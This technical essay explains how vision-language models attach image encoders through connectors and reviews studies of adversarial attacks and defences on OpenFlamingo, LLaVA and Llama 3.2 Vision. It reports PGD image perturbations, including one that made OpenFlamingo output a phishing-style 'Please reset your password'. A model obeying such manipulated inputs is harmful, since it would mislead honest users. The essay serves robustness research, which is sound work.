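A language model's input is a list of vectors, one for each token of text. To add images, designers usually take a network already trained to process them, called the image encoder, and attach a connector that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use.

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) built this connector from the Perceiver's reading step and called it the Perceiver Resampler. Flamingo processes an image as follows.

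1. A large CNN, already trained to match images with text, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. For a video, it does this for one frame per second.
2. The Resampler's 64 learned latents attend to all these vectors and become 64 visual tokens, however large the image or long the video.
3. New cross-attention layers inside the language model let each text token read from the visual tokens of the image that came just before it.

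Training doesn't change the weights of the image encoder or the original layers of the language model. Each new layer's output is multiplied by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at 0, so at first the language model behaves exactly as it did without images.

The Resampler never reads pixels, so a perturbation has to pass through the CNN before it reaches the latents.

Alayrac and colleagues trained small versions of Flamingo with different connectors and compared their overall scores. To calculate the score, they divided the model's result on each of five benchmarks by the best published result and averaged the ratios. The score was 70.7 with the Resampler, 66.7 with an ordinary transformer and 66.6 with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a short stack of linear layers with nonlinear functions between them. Changing the image encoder from the CNN to a ViT from CLIP had a slightly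 larger effect, lowering the score to 64.9.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) compresses the image further. Its connector, the Q-Former, has 32 learned queries that alternate between attending to one another and attending to the image encoder's output. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers, or 24,576 numbers. This is about a tenth of the output of one of its image encoders, a ViT that produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers. The Q-Former's output is also much smaller than the image itself, unlike the ImageNet Perceiver's latent array.

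The Q-Former's training also encourages it to discard information. Before Li and colleagues connect it to a language model, they train it to match images with captions and to generate captions. The part that generates text has no direct access to the image features, so the queries have to extract all the visual information used to generate the caption. Li and colleagues describe the result as an information bottleneck that removes irrelevant visual information.

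An attack can still get through by making false information look relevant. If a perturbation makes the encoder's features for a dog resemble those for a cat, a connector trained to pass on information about the objects in a picture will pass on "cat".

### Which connectors are common now?

LLaVA, a widely studied open model, uses a much simpler connector. As *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) explains, a two-layer MLP converts each patch's feature vector separately and keeps all the patches. LLaVA-1.5 reads 336 × 336 pixel images in 14 × 14 pixel patches, so it passes 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens to the language model. Qwen2.5-VL first merges each group of four neighbouring patches, cutting the number of tokens to a quarter. Idefics2, another open model, uses a Perceiver resampler.

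Simple projection of this kind now seems to be more common. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) reports that it has gained popularity even among the leading models, while designs that insert cross-attention into the language model have become less popular because they require more computation. *SAVERA* (2026) also describes MLP connectors as widely used in models that follow instructions about images. But latent arrays are still used. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) names resamplers and MLPs as the two dominant designs, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) considers Perceiver-style compression an important strategy for high-resolution images, which otherwise produce far more tokens than the text does.

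*Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,000 papers, found only small changes in what researchers study. It measured upward trends of 0.6 percentage points for projection layers and 0.5 for cross-attention.

It is also unclear which connector works better on unaltered images. *LLaVA-UHD v4* cites one study that attributed large gains to a connector that preserves the image's layout, and another that found that the connector hardly mattered compared with image resolution and the number of visual tokens.

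A model can also process all modalities in one transformer from the start, without a separate connector. This is called early fusion, and Meta's Llama 4 reportedly uses it. The original Perceiver did something similar when it processed video and sound as one list.

### Can a second input protect a model?

Combining several inputs could protect a model because they may contain evidence for the same answer. Suppose that a system recognises an action by adding the scores of a video network and a sound network, and that the correct label leads its closest rival by 2 points on video and 3 on sound. An attacker who alters only the video would have to reduce the video lead by just over 2 points to fool the video network, but by more than 5 to fool the whole system.

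The extra 3 points help only if the attacker can't shift the video scores that far. A network's scores usually have no upper limit, and a white-box attack can often move them a long way. Limiting each input's influence would be safer. If three inputs had one vote each, an attacker who controlled one could not outvote the other two as long as they agreed. With only two inputs, a disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong.

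A joint representation may make it easier for one input to dominate, because an attacker can also change how much weight the model gives that input. When the Perceiver processed 12,544 video blocks and 480 audio segments, audio made up 3.7% of the input elements. If all attention scores start equal, a latent gives audio 3.7% of its attention. Raising every audio score by ln(12,544/480), or about 3.3, would increase that share to half. A system that adds the output scores of separate networks with fixed weights doesn't have this weakness, although those scores can still be extreme.

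Adding an input gives an attacker another target. In a model that reads text and images, the images are probably easier to attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that continuous, high-dimensional images are far more susceptible to manipulation than text, which consists of discrete tokens.

In an early study, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Yang and colleagues attacked one input at a time in models for action recognition, object detection and sentiment analysis. Altering a single input could make a model fail even when the others were intact and indicated the correct answer. Their defence trained the model to compare its inputs and block the one that was inconsistent with the rest. This made the models more robust to such attacks without harming performance on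 unaltered data, so redundant inputs can help if the model is trained to compare them.

Losing an input is a different problem from having it attacked. In the example with video and sound, removing the video leaves the correct label 3 points ahead, whereas an attack on the video can push it behind. *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (2022), by Ma and colleagues, found that transformers were sensitive to missing inputs, and that the best way of combining inputs depended on the dataset, even for the same transformer.

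A Perceiver can process an incomplete input without any change to its architecture. Without the audio segments, the softmax divides each latent's attention among the video blocks. The accuracy of the output then depends on training, for example on whether one stream was sometimes missing, as in video dropout. Such training helps the model work without an input but does not train it to detect a false one.

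The redundancy argument applies much less to image captioning. A prompt such as "A photo of" contains no information about the picture, so it can't help the model correct a misreading of the image. A model could guess a likely answer to "What colour is the banana?" from the text alone, but a model that relied on such guesses would be of little use.

### Attacks on OpenFlamingo

OpenFlamingo is an open implementation of Flamingo and includes a Perceiver Resampler. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked a version that combines a CLIP ViT with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They had full access to the weights and ran 500 steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size. They searched for changes to the image that made a correct caption or answer as unlikely as possible.

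The table gives CIDEr scores for captions, which measure how closely a caption matches several written by people and give more weight to rare words. The lowest possible score is 0, and good models can exceed 100. Correct captions randomly assigned to the wrong images scored about 3. The table also gives accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge. In the tests with four examples, the prompt also contained four other images with their captions or answers, and the attacker did not alter any of these.

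| Attack | Captions, no examples | Captions, four examples | OK-VQA, no examples | OK-VQA, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.01 | 94.56 | 34.72% | 32.92% |
| 1/255 | 9.59 | 11.30 | 1.92% | 1.86% |
| 4/255 | 1.69 | 2.14 | 1.14% | 1.12% |

At 4/255, the captions fitted the images less well than randomly assigned ones. The four unaltered examples offered almost no protection, perhaps because they showed the model what kind of answer to give but contained no evidence about the image it had to caption.

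Extra images did help an attacker who could alter them too. Schlarmann and Hein also tried to make the model output the exact sentence "Please reset your password". At 1/255, they succeeded for 51.66% of images without examples and 53.20% with four unaltered examples in the prompt. When they could also alter the examples, the rate rose to 86.00%. At 4/255, it was 100% in every case. They were concerned that a third party could post an altered image online and cause an honest user's model to produce a misleading caption.

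These are perhaps the closest published results to an attack on a Perceiver. They show that passing an image through a small set of latents does not make a model robust, and that PGD can find harmful changes even when its gradients pass through that step. They don't show that the Resampler is a weak point, because CLIP's image encoder comes first. If the encoder's features already represent the wrong object, a connector that receives only those features can't reliably recover the right one.

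An attacker can also use the connector to try to make the model produce a particular output, as in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025).

### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compares two models with different connectors. LLaVA-1.5-13B uses a projection. Like Flamingo, Llama 3.2 Vision inserts cross-attention layers into its language model, but it has no latent array. Fox and colleagues used PGD to attack 500 images from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

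| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 (7.0) | 36.2 (6.6) |
| 4/255 | 80.6 (6.8) | 32.4 (10.4) |
| 8/255 | 79.0 (8.4) | 33.0 (9.8) |
| 16/255 | 76.8 (10.6) | 36.2 (6.6) |
| 128/255 | 67.4 (20.0) | 37.4 (5.4) |
| 255/255 | 51.4 (36.0) | 31.4 (10.2) |

(Llama's accuracy on unaltered images was 41.6% in the run for the last row.)

Llama lost a larger share of its accuracy on unaltered images than LLaVA did at every budget up to 16/255. At 4/255, it lost 24% of its correct answers and LLaVA lost 8%. Llama did better by this measure only at 128/255 and above, where the changes are easy to see. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama could be considered more robust in this setup, because its largest loss was 10.4 points and LLaVA's was 36.0. But Llama started with much lower accuracy, and it lost more points than LLaVA at 4/255 and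 8/255.

Llama's low starting score is also suspicious, since Meta reported 75.2% on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompts, image processing or settings did not suit the model. Their lenient scoring accepted any answer that contained a reference answer or formed part of one, so "no" would count as correct if the reference answer were "snow".

The attack was probably too weak to rank the models. It took only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo at 1/255 and lowered its caption score to 38.57 with 10 steps and to 7.49 with 5,000. Llama's accuracy also rose from 33.0% to 37.4% as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, although too few steps could also explain it. Malik and colleagues used a stronger attack at 8/255 and reduced the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on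 OK-VQA to 0%.

Even a strong attack on these two models would not isolate the effect of the connector, because the models differ in almost everything else. Llama has a larger image encoder and a smaller language model. Meta trained it on about 6 billion image-text pairs, while the original LLaVA was trained on fewer than a million examples. Any of these differences could affect robustness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues in which neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model made such models more robust, but the encoder's training and the connector remain possible explanations.

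A fair test of how the connector affects robustness would keep the image encoder, language model and training data the same and change only the connector. *SAVERA* describes such a set of models, built to compare projection layers, resamplers and other connectors with the same frozen encoder and language model. Attacking models like these could test how robust each connector is. The test should also vary the number of visual tokens separately, because a resampler with 64 tokens and an MLP with 576 differ both in how they process the image and in how much information they pass to the language model.

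### Replacing the image encoder

Many multimodal models take their image encoder from CLIP, so a robust version of that encoder could protect all of them. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a form of adversarial training for this purpose, known as FARE. Write φ for the encoder during training and φ₀ for the original one. FARE adjusts φ to minimise

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

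averaged over the training images. In other words, the new encoder's features for an altered image should stay close to the original encoder's features for the unaltered one. This needs no labels. As Croce and colleagues note, the new encoder can then replace CLIP's in an existing multimodal model, because its features still mean the same thing to the rest of the model.

Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's original features limits how robust an encoder can become. They instead used encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on large sets of web images and text, and trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them. The table gives caption scores (CIDEr) on 500 images for LLaVA-1.5-7B with different encoders. The stronger attack uses several correct captions as targets and runs again, with more precise arithmetic, on the images that survive a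 first round.

| Image encoder | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 77.31 | 53.46 | 29.34 | 11.34 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, trained on web data | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H, larger | 122.66 | 109.73 | 87.79 | 57.23 |

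AdvXLCLIP-L scored almost as well as CLIP on unaltered images and three times as high as FARE under the stronger attack. On OK-VQA, its accuracy under the same attack was 26.60%, compared with 8.08% for FARE and 0% for CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP's encoder, so its advantage doesn't come from extra parameters.

The choice of attack again makes a large difference. Under the weaker attack at 8/255, FARE seemed to keep almost half of its caption score, but it kept only a sixth under the stronger one.

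Robustness in a classifier did not carry over well to captioning. The ViT-B/16 trained adversarially on ImageNet had the lowest score on unaltered images and did worse than FARE under the stronger attack. The ViT-B/16 is also a smaller network, which may explain part of the gap. Malik and colleagues attribute most of the gap to training, because an encoder trained on ImageNet's class labels doesn't learn how images relate to language.

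Even the better robust encoders reduce accuracy on unaltered images in TextVQA, where the model has to read writing in photographs. Accuracy was 42.86% with CLIP, 38.98% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE. Reading letters depends on fine detail, which an encoder may learn to ignore when it learns to withstand small changes.

Malik and colleagues then applied adversarial training to the connector and language model and kept the encoder fixed. The table gives scores averaged over two captioning datasets, with the stronger attack at 8/255.

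| Model | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| CLIP encoder, rest adversarially trained | 54.8 | 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L encoder, rest adversarially trained | 92.1 | 43.5 |

The robust encoder raised the score under attack by about 40 points, while adversarial training of the connector and language model added only 2. With CLIP's fragile encoder, the same training nearly halved the score on unaltered images and gave no protection. The connector and language model evidently can't learn to compensate for features that an attacker controls. Training them helped more with questions, raising average accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

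Measurements inside the model also suggest that the vulnerability comes from the encoder. Malik and colleagues compared the visual tokens that LLaVA's connector produced for altered and unaltered images. With CLIP, their average cosine similarity was 0.53, so the attack had distorted the tokens before the language model received them. With the robust encoder and adversarial training of the rest of the model, it was about 0.95.

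Adding random noise to the altered image raised CLIP's figure to 0.71 and restored much of the model's performance. The improvement persisted when the attack averaged its loss over many noisy copies. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold against a white-box attacker who adapts fully to the defence, so adding noise protects the model much less than a robust encoder does.

If most of the damage occurs in the encoder, the choice between a latent array and an MLP may matter little for robustness. The results for OpenFlamingo are compatible with this. Malik and colleagues gave it the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder, and it outperformed versions with CLIP and FARE on every task, so the encoder's benefit extends to a model that reads its image features through latents. Their score averages performance on altered and unaltered images, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the altered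 ones.
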